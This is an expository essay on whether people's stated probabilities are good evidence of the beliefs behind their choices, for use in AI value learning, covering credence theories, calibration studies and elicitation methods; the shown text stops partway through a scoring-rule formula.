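# Self-Reported Probabilities as Evidence About Beliefs in Value Learning

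## Value learning, credences and stated probabilities

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on it. The evidence is mostly choices, such as the posts a user opens, the restaurant a pedestrian walks to, or the answer a rater prefers out of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods in use today, people compare pairs of an AI's outputs, a program typically fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the AI trains to score well on that function. Some proposals are more ambitious. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes an AI that learns from human behaviour an explicit function for what humans care about, and then pursues it more capably than people could. The discussion under the essay adds that to do better than people, an AI needs a good model of the mistakes they make.

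Many of those mistakes begin with a false belief. For example, someone may cross town to a shop that closed last week because they think it is still open. To interpret the trip correctly, an AI needs a human belief model, meaning its own account of what the person believed when choosing. One way to build such a model is to ask people how probable they think things are and treat their answers as data. Whether those answers are good data depends on a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

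### What an umbrella reveals

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the act will lead to it. According to expected utility theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The theory wrongly predicts what people do in many situations, but value learning methods commonly use it, with random noise added, to describe human choice.

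The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0 for her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she would leave it at home. An AI that learns only the order of the outcomes has therefore not learned enough to choose for her, because the choice also depends on how far apart their utilities are.

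The zero and the unit of a utility scale carry no meaning, which allows a simplification. Set "wet" to 0 and "dry with free hands" to 1. One number, u, then remains to be learned: the utility of being dry but encumbered. It is 0.5 in the first version of the example and 1/3 in the second. Write π (the Greek letter, nothing to do with circles) for the walker's credence in rain. Taking the umbrella has expected utility u, leaving it has 1 − π, and so she takes it when

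u > 1 − π, or equally, π + u > 1.

An observer who sees someone take an umbrella learns only that the person's credence in rain and u add up to more than 1. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.9 and a u of 0.2, because she is nearly sure it will rain but hates carrying things. Ben has a credence of 0.2 and a u of 0.9, because he hardly minds carrying an umbrella. Both take one. An AI that assumes they both believed an official forecast of 0.2 will conclude that u is above 0.8 for each of them. This is right about Ben, but the AI's mistake about what Ann believed has made it badly wrong about what she wants. If Ann later lets the AI pack her bag on a day when they both put the probability of rain at 0.3, it will pack the umbrella, even though leaving it is worth 0.7 to her and taking it only 0.2.

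People face this ambiguity when they interpret each other's behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers utilities, beliefs and biases together from routes on a small map of restaurants. In one case, an agent takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop on the map is closed. The agent may have been avoiding a tempting donut store, or it may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café. Neither the program nor human participants who saw the same route ruled out either explanation. Across the experiment's two routes, explanations based on false belief or plain preference ranked above those based on temptation.

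Economists encountered the problem in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked out what six types of proposer would offer. He combined two utility functions, one selfish and one that counts both players' payoffs equally, with three sets of beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept an offer of a given size. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish players who do so because of their beliefs about what the other player will accept.

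The same thing happens when the learner is a machine. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and chooses between two short stretches of movement on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers the stretch that heads left. If the learner has an accurate model of the grid, assumes that she does too, and treats her choice as a judgement of which moves are best, it will infer a large reward on the left, where there is nothing she wants.

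The problem extends beyond toy grids. In a study with human participants, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's beliefs about an AI's abilities change the comparisons they give, and that priming shifts both. For example, a rater may prefer that a self-driving car take the short road along the cliff if they think the car is flawless, but the long way round if they expect it to slip. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a separate error term in the learned reward for inaccuracy in the beliefs that a learner computes, on top of the ordinary error from having a limited number of comparisons. Observing more behaviour does not solve the problem in general, because many pairs of values and decision procedures fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong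 and Mindermann showed in 2018 and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recounts.

Asking Ann for her credences can help because her umbrella choices alone, however many we observe, cannot determine u. If she takes the umbrella when her credence is 0.85 and leaves it when her credence is 0.75, her u must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. Manski drew the same conclusion for economics, arguing that the study of decisions under partial information "cannot prosper on choice data alone" and that researchers should also collect people's own probabilities for events that concern them, such as losing a job or the future course of their income. However, the calculation for Ann used her actual credences, and the probabilities she states when asked may be different.

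### The event, the credence and the report

A forecaster announces each evening how likely it is to rain the next day. The event A is rain the next day, her underlying credence π is how confident she is that it will rain, and her stated probability q is the number she announces. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) introduced this notation and compares the situation to land surveying. A surveyor's readings of distances and angles correspond to q, and the true distances between the points correspond to π. We can record q in the evening and check A the next day, but no one can observe π.

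Lindley and colleagues also assume that, given the forecaster's credence π, her stated probability q does not depend on the weather. She can only respond to tomorrow's weather through her beliefs about it, so her statement is evidence about rain only through her credence. This assumption seems fair when her errors are honest mistakes in expressing confidence as a number.

A farmer with hay to cut might listen to her because he cares about A, and he would gladly use a better instrument instead. An AI trying to work out why she took her umbrella cares about π, and tomorrow's weather is mostly irrelevant to it. Forecasting researchers have long separated these two interests. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, uses "consistency" for the match between a forecaster's judgement and her forecast, and "quality" for the match between the forecast and what happens. Much of the research on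 probability judgements measures quality. A value learner needs consistency first, which is much harder to check.

### Misreports, incoherence and miscalibration

A misreport is a gap between q and π, whether or not the forecaster intends it. She may shade her number to please an employer, or she may be poor at expressing her confidence as a number. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, found that participants in a forecasting study tended to answer 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event. Such a 0.5 could be a real credence or a way of declining the question, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

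Several probabilities, whether q's or π's, are incoherent if together they break the laws of probability. Lindley and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both. The first two figures imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for rain on both days, so the three are incoherent. In their model π is coherent by definition, so the incoherence must have arisen when the forecaster put her credences into numbers. Theories of what a credence is differ on whether real people's credences are coherent.

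Miscalibration is a mismatch between the probabilities given to events and how often those events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.6, on 30% of the days when she gives it 0.3, and so on. Testing calibration therefore requires a series of forecasts.

Any one of these faults can occur without the other two. Suppose half the days in a season start cloudy and half start clear. It rains on 90% of the cloudy days and 30% of the clear ones, so it rains on 60% of days overall. The forecaster sees the sky, so her credence in rain is 0.9 on cloudy days and 0.3 on clear ones.

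**Misreport only.** She announces 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain every day. Her two numbers add up to 1, and it rains on 60% of the days to which she gives 0.6, so her reports are coherent and calibrated. But they differ from her credences by 0.3 every day. Forecasters who always state the overall frequency are a standard reference case in meteorology, and Yates explains that their reports don't distinguish one day from another. This affects the usual score for forecasts, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), where lower is better. The constant 0.6 scores 0.24 and her real credences score 0.15, a difference that a check of calibration alone would miss.

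**Incoherence only.** Now she answers honestly, but two interviewers ask her about rain tomorrow in different ways. One prompts her to think about the season, and she answers 0.6. The other prompts her to think about the clouds, and she answers 0.9 or 0.3. Suppose each answer matches her confidence when she thinks about it that way. Her answers are also calibrated, since it rains after 60% of the 0.6 answers, 90% of the 0.9 answers and 30% of the 0.3 answers. Yet every day she gives two different probabilities for the same event. Lindley and colleagues describe a similar case, in which thinking about specific scenarios and thinking about an economic model produce different probabilities of an energy crisis.

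**Miscalibration only.** On certain days she believes that the probability of rain is 2/3, says 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for no rain, and it rains on half of those days. A farmer can correct for this by remembering, as Lindley and colleagues put it, that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2". The same correction would mislead a value learner. Suppose her u is 0.4. With a credence of 2/3 she takes her umbrella, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. An AI that corrects her credence to 1/2 before explaining the choice will wrongly conclude that her u is above 0.5. It should use the uncorrected 2/3 because she acted on that belief, even though it was a poor guide to the rain.

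The reverse error is just as easy to make. Yates points out that perfectly coherent forecasts can still be worthless for predicting events. The forecaster who always announces 0.6 shows that coherent and calibrated reports can also be worthless for finding out what the forecaster thinks on a particular day.

### Log-odds and Bayes' rule

Probabilities are awkward for describing errors because they stop at 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability p, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limits. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and 0.2 becomes −1.39. An error of up to one unit in either direction covers 0.27 to 0.73 around a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.87 to 0.98 around 0.95. Lindley and colleagues prefer this scale partly because they think people judge probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than those in the middle.

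Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI cannot see the sky and thinks it equally likely that the forecaster's credence today is 0.9 or 0.3. She says "0.9". If she is four times as likely to say this when her credence is 0.9 as when it is 0.3, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the AI should be 80% sure that her credence is 0.9. In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition: 0 + 1.39 = 1.39.

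The factor of four came from an error model, a probability distribution for what a person will state given what the person believes. Everything the AI learned from her announcement depends on this model. For the forecaster who announces 0.6 whatever the sky looks like, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the announcement doesn't change the AI's uncertainty about her credence.

A person's stated probability tells an AI something about what the person believes only if the number varies with their credence and the AI has some idea how. To learn what the person wants, the AI also needs the credence to be the one behind the person's choice. Suppose Ann took her umbrella one morning when her credence in rain was 0.9. The day stayed dry, and when someone asks her that evening how likely rain had been, she answers "0.5". She may be accurately reporting her present opinion of that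 morning's clouds, but an AI that uses this figure to explain why she took the umbrella will get her values wrong.

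## Choosing what the reports should estimate

Ann's umbrella was easy to interpret because the example gave her a credence of 0.9. Philosophers disagree about whether real people have anything so definite. Jackson recounts in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* that early writers often used credences to model ideally rational agents without making clear whether actual people have them. Many philosophers now treat a credence as something close to ordinary confidence, which can be vague and incoherent. An AI that uses stated probabilities as data has to take some position on what a credence is, because that affects what a report is evidence of.

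### What a credence might be

Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926) ties credence to action, describing the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The argument is that beliefs have to explain what people do, and the strength of a feeling doesn't do that by itself. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) adds that any act with something at stake is a gamble. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb bets her life that she has looked the right way for the country she is in, whether or not she feels or says anything about it. On the betting definition, your credence in A is n if you would buy or sell for n a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, with both amounts in units of utility.

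If credences are dispositions to act, someone who says "0.8" is making a prediction about herself. She is well placed to make it, because she has spent more time watching herself than anyone else has, but she can get it wrong. This account suits a value learner in one way, since she is predicting the same dispositions that drive her choices. But dispositions to act also depend on desires. Jackson repeats an example from Meacham and Weisberg, in which people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. An AI that inferred their credences from their behaviour alone might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous, so asking them would give a better answer.

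On another view, credences are theoretical posits that help explain behaviour, and no state in the person corresponds to them. Representation theorems support this view mathematically. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions (for example, anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water), then there are credences and utilities for which that person chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person's credences are whatever numbers play this role. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved away from his earlier psychological account and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

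On the posit account, a stated probability is more behaviour to explain, so the AI should look for the credences, utilities and error model that together best fit everything the person does and says. Suppose two combinations fit everything Ann ever does and says equally well. One includes a strong belief in rain and a strong dislike of carrying things, and the other includes weaker versions of both. On this account there may be no further fact about which is right, even though the AI's choice between them can change how it should act on her behalf. Real people's preferences also violate the conditions of the theorems, so which credences fit best depends partly on which of their choices the AI counts as mistakes.

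Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that a credence is an ordinary belief whose content includes a probability. On their account, a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain believes that the probability of rain is 0.7, whereas on the traditional view she has an attitude of strength 0.7 towards "it will rain". They mean evidential probability, which is how well a body of evidence supports a proposition. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a double-headed or a double-tailed coin next. After the first toss, the second is certain to land one way, but anyone who knows the setup and not the first result should give heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2.

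The most favourable account for self-reports is that credences are beliefs about probability. Saying "0.7" would then express a belief in the same way that saying "the shop is closed" does, and nobody would have to turn a feeling into a number. Lennertz (2025) defends a version of this account in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* and points out that people have complicated thoughts that compare probabilities, which are easier to understand if probabilities are among the things people think about. Still, someone who believes only that rain is "likely" and has to give a number will state something more precise than she believes.

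The main objection Lennertz considers is Konek's example of Amy, who knows that her parcel has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Her evidence settles the matter, but she can't do the mathematics. She believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, so she doesn't believe that it is 0.5. Yet she would accept an even bet on the parcel, and it would make sense for her to ring a neighbour to check the porch. Lennertz replies that Amy accepts 0.5 as a working assumption without believing it, much as an engineer might use Newton's laws while thinking them false. He leaves open whether this acceptance counts as a credence.

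Amy's case shows why people collecting reports should word their questions carefully. She may correctly answer "0 or 1, and I don't know which" if we ask what probability her evidence supports, but she will probably say 0.5, the number that explains the call to the neighbour, if we ask how confident she is. Jackson also recommends asking people how confident they are, but because most people don't know the technical term "credence". Lennertz's reply suggests that we should be somewhat cautious about reusing an answer, because what a person accepts can reasonably change from one practical situation to another.

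The tense of the question matters too. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people should judge any claim about evidential probability by the evidence they have now, even a claim they made when they knew less. On their account, Ann's "0.5" on the evening of the dry day was a proper answer to the question of how likely rain had been. To learn why she took her umbrella, an AI should ask what she thought that morning.

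Finally, for many propositions, people may have no credence until someone asks. Holding a number for everything one might be asked about would take an enormous memory. Lindley and colleagues contrast a coin with a thumbtack. Nearly everyone gives 0.5 for the coin and keeps giving it, but different ways of thinking about how the thumbtack will land can lead the same person to very different figures. Asking repeatedly doesn't help much, since people remember what they said last time and may give the same answer only for that reason.

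If people construct their credences on demand, a stated probability is evidence about which considerations the question brought to mind and how the person weighed them. It is evidence about an earlier choice only to the extent that the same considerations came to mind then. It may be better evidence about later choices, since the person now has a number to act on. An AI that takes this possibility seriously should ask the question as close as it can to the moment of choice and in similar circumstances.

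Each of these accounts may be right about different propositions. A farmer probably has a settled disposition about rain but not about an energy crisis ten years away. A value learner can reasonably let π stand for whatever level of confidence guided the choice, and treat the disagreement between the accounts as a source of uncertainty about how closely q tracks π.

### Being wrong about one's own credence

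Even if Ann has a definite credence, she may not know what it is. Several philosophers have argued that a rational person must know, and one of their arguments uses bets. Write π(A) for Ann's credence in rain. That this credence is 0.9 is itself a proposition, so she can have a credence in that as well. Suppose π(A) is 0.9, but she is only 60% sure that it is, which we can write as

π(π(A) = 0.9) = 0.6.

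She should then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.9. If she sells one at that price, she will have to pay out $1 and lose 40 cents, whether or not it rains. In this tradition, the standard sign of irrationality is considering a set of bets fair when it is bound to lose money. It seems to follow that a rational person must be certain of her own credences, and right about them.

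Roush replies that, by the same reasoning, anyone who bets on a coin that has already landed under a cup would be irrational. If the coin landed heads, a person who sells a ticket on heads for 60 cents is also going to lose 40 cents, but she loses because she doesn't know how it landed, and that isn't irrational. A sure loss has to be a loss in every possible outcome, and Ann's credence could have been something other than 0.9. Those who use the argument keep her credence in rain fixed because they want to test the odds she actually offers. But the odds she offers on this ticket come from her 0.6, so they should keep the 0.6 fixed and let her credence in rain vary, since that is what she is betting on.

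This reply seems right insofar as it shows that people can be uncertain about their own credences without being irrational. Someone who says "about 0.7, but I'm not sure that's what I really think" is being coherent, and the AI should use that qualification to allow for a wider gap between q and π. A coherent and confident speaker can also be mistaken about what she believes.

Roush's main example is implicit bias. She cites a 2004 study by Bertrand and colleagues in which the racial associations of a name affected how people treated otherwise similar résumés. Many people who would treat résumés this way sincerely deny believing that minority candidates are less competent. Roush counts willingness to act as part of belief, so she concludes that these people are wrong about their own beliefs. She argues that in such cases people's actions can be better evidence of their credences than their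 statements.

The conclusion depends on Ramsey's account, and that matters for value learning. If an AI takes the employer's denial as accurate, it has to explain the hiring decisions in some other way, perhaps as a dislike of certain candidates. If it takes the decisions as showing a belief about competence, it can attribute to the employer an ordinary wish to hire the best person, together with a false belief. Habit or aversion, as with the cockroach, is another possibility. What the AI should do on the employer's behalf depends heavily on which explanation is right, and neither the denial nor the decisions alone can establish that. Roush doesn't suggest that people are usually this wrong about themselves. They plan their days around what they expect to do, which would be impossible if they knew little about their own beliefs.

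### Two questions to ask of one report

Suppose now that the forecaster has a credence π and announces q. Lindley and colleagues distinguish two things that an investigator might do with her announcement. In what they call the internal approach, the investigator estimates her credence π. In the external approach, the investigator updates his own probability that it will rain. Both draw on three distributions, all of which describe the investigator's opinions:

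- p(A) is his own probability of rain before he hears from her.
- p(π | A) is what he expects her credence to be on days when it will rain, with a matching distribution for dry days. It describes her ability to judge the weather.
- p(q | π) is what he expects her to announce if her credence is π. It describes her ability to report her own confidence, and is the error model introduced earlier.

The assumption that her announcement depends on the weather only through her credence becomes

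p(q | π, A) = p(q | π).

For the internal approach, the investigator first works out how probable each credence was before she spoke, by averaging over wet and dry days, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(π) = p(π | A) p(A) + p(π | not A) p(not A)

p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) p(π).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For the external approach, he averages over her possible credences to find how probable her announcement is on wet days, does the same for dry days, and applies Bayes' rule to the weather:

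p(q | A) = Σ p(q | π) p(π | A), summing over the values of π

p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) p(A).

Lindley and colleagues work through a numerical example in log-odds. The investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 for rain. He expects the forecaster's credence to have log-odds around 1 (a probability of 0.73) on wet days and around −1 (0.27) on dry days, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. He expects her announcement to scatter around her credence with a standard deviation of 0.5. She announces 0.67, which is 0.7 in log-odds.

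To estimate her credence, he takes a weighted average of what she said and what he would have expected her to believe. The weight on her announcement is 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for his expectation. Given her announcement, he thinks rain is 75% likely, so his expectation is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 in log-odds, which is also a probability of 0.66. He concludes that her credence is close to the one she announced.

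The 75% came from the external calculation. Her announcements vary because her credences vary and because she reports them imperfectly, so their variance on days of either kind is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. For two bell curves with means of 1 and −1 and this variance, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2q/1.25 = 1.6q, where q is her announced log-odds. Here that is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The prior of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the final log-odds are also 1.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

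| The forecaster announces | Estimate of her credence | Investigator's probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The last column is higher because the investigator thinks the forecaster is too cautious. With these numbers, even if he knew her credence exactly, he would double its log-odds to get his own. Lindley and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a meteorologist who says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. An investigator who knows this can be sure of rain when she says 0.6, though nothing in her record suggests that she is sure of it herself.

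The two approaches give the same answer if the investigator would adopt the forecaster's credence as his own if he knew it, which amounts to thinking that her credences are calibrated. The more he doubts their calibration, the more it matters which question he is answering.

Both approaches depend on distributions that are hard to obtain, and Lindley and colleagues concede that no one has yet shown whether people can supply them for realistic problems. The internal approach requires less, because the investigator can judge p(π) directly, without considering how good the forecaster is at predicting rain. Simon French suggested that what the investigator expects the forecaster to believe may depend on the investigator's own view of the weather, and Lindley and colleagues think shared data might explain this. An AI that has read the same weather report as the forecaster would count that evidence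 twice if it treated her announcement as entirely new.

The independence assumption also looks weaker if people construct their credences when asked. Suppose Ann took her umbrella and hurried out of the house with a credence of 0.6 in rain, having hardly looked at the sky. When someone asks for her credence at the bus stop, she remembers the dark clouds and says "0.9". If π is the credence that guided her choice, her answer contains information about the weather that π did not, because she is more likely to remember dark clouds if there were some. An AI that relied on the assumption would take her 0.9 as evidence of a confidence she didn't have when she took the umbrella.

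### Explaining a choice and making the next one

Correcting a report for miscalibration answers the external question. It replaces "she says 0.9" with "when she says 0.9, it rains 57% of the time", which is a statement about rain. As with the forecaster whose 2/3 meant 1/2, the 57% figure is wrong for explaining a past choice, though it can be the right one to use when making the next choice.

Suppose Ben says one morning that the probability of rain is 0.9, and takes his umbrella. Assume that he reports his credences accurately, and that it rains on only 57% of the days when he says this. As before, u is the utility of being dry but encumbered, and he takes the umbrella when his credence and u add up to more than 1. From his credence of 0.9 and his choice, we can infer that u is above 0.1. If other choices show that u is 0.3, taking the umbrella made sense to him, since its utility of 0.3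 was more than the 0.1 he expected from leaving it at home.

The next day Ben says "0.9" again and asks the AI to pack his bag. If the AI has no better source on the weather, its own probability of rain should be 0.57. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.43 and taking it is worth 0.3, so the AI should not pack it, although Ben would have. The AI needs the corrected probability to get him what he wants today, even though it needed his mistaken credence to interpret yesterday's choice.

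If the AI had used 0.57 for both steps, it would have inferred from yesterday's choice that u is above 0.43. It would then have packed the umbrella today, since packing it is better than leaving it at home whenever u is above 0.43. The same thing will happen whenever an AI uses one corrected credence both to explain a choice and to make the next one. The AI assumes that the person acted sensibly on the corrected belief, so the choice looks right by that belief and the AI repeats the person's mistake.

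Ben may prefer that the AI follow his instructions, or at least explain why his umbrella isn't in the bag. Whether an assistant should act on a better belief than the one a person holds depends partly on what that person wants from it. If the AI only needs to predict what Ben will do, it should use 0.9 throughout.

### What calibration curves can reveal

The figure of 57% comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four defence colleges and took the surveys as part of their courses. Each survey asked for the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

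The study plots a calibration curve from the 50,408 judgements that officials gave as percentages, showing what fraction of statements were true at each stated probability. A calibrated group's curve would be a straight diagonal line, but the officials' curve is much flatter. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

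When 775 lay people recruited online took the same survey as one of the American cohorts, they were roughly as overconfident as the officials. Practised forecasters seem to do better. The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events over several years, and outcomes they gave a 95% probability happened about 85% of the time. However, Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. The analysts made those forecasts as part of their professional work, whereas the officials answered a survey quickly, so the setting may matter as much as the people.

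To recalibrate someone's reports, an AI can group their past answers by the probability stated, find how often the claims in each group turned out to be true, and substitute that frequency the next time the person states the same probability. Thirty-five judgements spread over ten levels of probability leave only three or four at each level, too few to estimate a frequency. An AI will therefore often have to use a correction curve estimated from other people's answers. Such a curve would at least have moved nearly all the officials' reports in the right direction, but it would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

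These curves compare q with what happened, so they don't measure π. A curve can show overconfidence even if everyone's credences are perfectly calibrated. The model of Lindley and colleagues illustrates this, because the external calculation uses only the total variance of the announcements, regardless of how much comes from varying credences and how much from errors in reporting them.

Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that two forecasters, Carl and Dina, each announce log-odds of rain that are normally distributed with a mean of 1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, and a variance of 4. When either says "0.9", which is 2.2 in log-odds, the actual log-odds of rain are 2 × 2.2/4 = 1.1, so it rains 75% of the time. Carl always says exactly what he thinks, so his credence on those days is 0.9 and he is overconfident. Dina's credences have a variance of only 2 in log-odds, and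 the other 2 comes from random errors in putting them into numbers. Her credences are perfectly calibrated, and they average 0.75 on the days when she says "0.9". Carl and Dina have the same calibration curve, and checking more of their forecasts against the weather will not distinguish them.

Other findings from the survey are weak evidence about which of the two the officials resemble. A random subset of answers used phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" instead of percentages, and the results were not meaningfully different. This suggests that the overconfidence isn't just a difficulty with numbers, though people can exaggerate in words too. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. That is too short to learn much about world affairs, so the training may have changed how officials used the scale. It may also have convinced them they knew less than they thought,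 in which case their credences changed too.

The officials' errors were also larger at high probabilities than at low ones. The gap between stated probability and frequency was 33 percentage points at the high end and 22 at the low end, even though giving a statement 90% is logically the same as giving its negation 10%. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* interprets this as a tendency to believe false statements. A tendency to agree with survey statements could produce the same pattern without anyone believing them.

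An AI needs evidence other than the weather to tell Carl from Dina. On days when one of them says "0.9", it could offer that person a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If both care only about the expected payout, Carl will pay up to 90 cents every time, while Dina's top price will vary from day to day and average about 75 cents.

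## Asking for probabilities and detecting misreports

Offering Carl and Dina a ticket every day is a demanding way to find out what they think, because they have to understand the offer, care about the money and work out a price. Most people who want a probability just ask for one. Bets and payments are worth the trouble only if they fix a problem with asking directly.

### Numbers, words and ranges

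The most direct method is to ask, "What is the percent chance that it will rain tomorrow?" This takes almost no effort, and it works for events that no one will be able to check, such as whether a user would have been happier in another job. But most people answer in multiples of 5 or 10, and some use little besides 0, 50 and 100. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed estimating how much a person rounds from their answers to many questions, then treating each answer as a range. An "80" from someone who sometimes says "83" probably means about 80, while a "50" from someone who only ever says 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything from 25 to 75.

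Rounding affects what we can infer about u when a person takes an umbrella, which she does if π + u > 1. Suppose Ann says "50%" and takes her umbrella. If she rounds to the nearest 10, her credence π is at most 0.55, so u is above 0.45. If she uses only 0, 50 and 100, π could be as high as 0.75, so we learn only that u is above 0.25.

Rounding doesn't explain all the 50s in surveys. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) connects the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean that they have no idea. An AI can follow up a "50%" by asking whether the person thinks both outcomes are equally likely or just doesn't know. But an answer of "I don't know" doesn't show that 0.5 is the wrong number. Amy couldn't do the mathematics that would tell her whether her parcel had arrived, so she would also say she didn't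 know, yet 0.5 still explained why she rang her neighbour.

Many people would rather say "probably" than "70%". One way to interpret such words is to treat each as a threshold. "It will probably rain" fits Ann's beliefs if her credence in rain is above, say, 0.7, and "it might rain" fits them if her credence is above 0.2. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) built a program on this idea in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The program tracks a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes, and infers the player's beliefs from a model of how people with various goals and beliefs would move. A language model translates sentences such as "the player thinks the key is probably in the red box" into formulas with thresholds, and the program rates each sentence by how well the inferred beliefs satisfy its formula. Its ratings correlated highly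 with those of people who had watched the same player.

A value learner can also use the thresholds in reverse, to infer credences from words without asking for numbers. If Ann says "it will probably rain" and leaves her umbrella at home, her credence is at least 0.7, so u is below 0.3. "Might" is less useful. If Ben says "it might rain" and takes his umbrella, his credence could be anything from 0.2 to 1, which tells us nothing about u. We could also assume that people who think rain is probable usually say so, which would put Ben's credence below 0.7 and his u above 0.3, but this fails if Ben habitually understates things. The thresholds presumably vary too, since a doctor's "might" about a tumour and a friend's "might" about coming to dinner may not mean the same probability.

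We can also ask for a range, such as "between 60% and 80%", which saves us from guessing how much the person rounded. Asking for a whole distribution is more demanding. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, showed people a bag of red and blue chips and had them draw a histogram of how likely it was that 0% of the chips were red, 10% were red, and so on up to 100%. Two people can agree that the next chip has a 1/3 chance of being red while one thinks the bag is nearly all one colour and the other thinks it is a moderate mixture. In the paper's example, seeing one red chip should raise the first person's estimate above 0.7 and the second person's only to 0.43. An AI could explain a bet on the first chip from the 1/3 alone, but it would need the whole distribution to work out what someone believed at a later choice, after seeing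 more evidence.

However, after seeing five chips, most participants gave new histograms that ignored their earlier ones completely or almost completely. Howe and colleagues interpret this as neglect of prior beliefs. But the first histograms may never have recorded much of a belief, since the participants knew nothing about the bag at that point and had to move the sliders somewhere. People who had received explicit information about the bag's likely contents ignored it less, which fits either explanation.

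### Bets against known odds

Someone who can't state a probability may still be able to choose between bets. We can offer Ann a choice between $10 if it rains tomorrow and a spinner that gives her a 70% chance of $10. If she prefers the bet on rain, her credence in rain is above 0.7. We then change the spinner's odds until she finds the two equally attractive. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because both options pay $10 or nothing and she should want the better chance of $10.

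Ann can report a number in one step by stating q. A computer then draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is above q, she swaps her rain ticket for a lottery with an r chance of $10. Otherwise, she keeps the ticket. She wants to swap when r is above her credence π and keep the ticket when r is below it, so her best q is π. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method.

This clever design depends on people seeing why it works. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions that Karni proposed in 2009. In the declarative version, people state a number. In the clock version, the lottery's odds rise until they choose to switch. When enough participants misunderstand the task, the clock version gives more accurate answers, partly because people are more likely to find the best strategy when they only have to decide at each moment whether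 to switch.

### Payment by a scoring rule

A scoring rule pays people according to the number they state and what then happens. Under the quadratic rule, with a top payment of $10, someone who states q for rain receives

10 × (1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if it rains, and 10 × (1 − q²) dollars if it doesn't.

If her credence is π, her expected payment is

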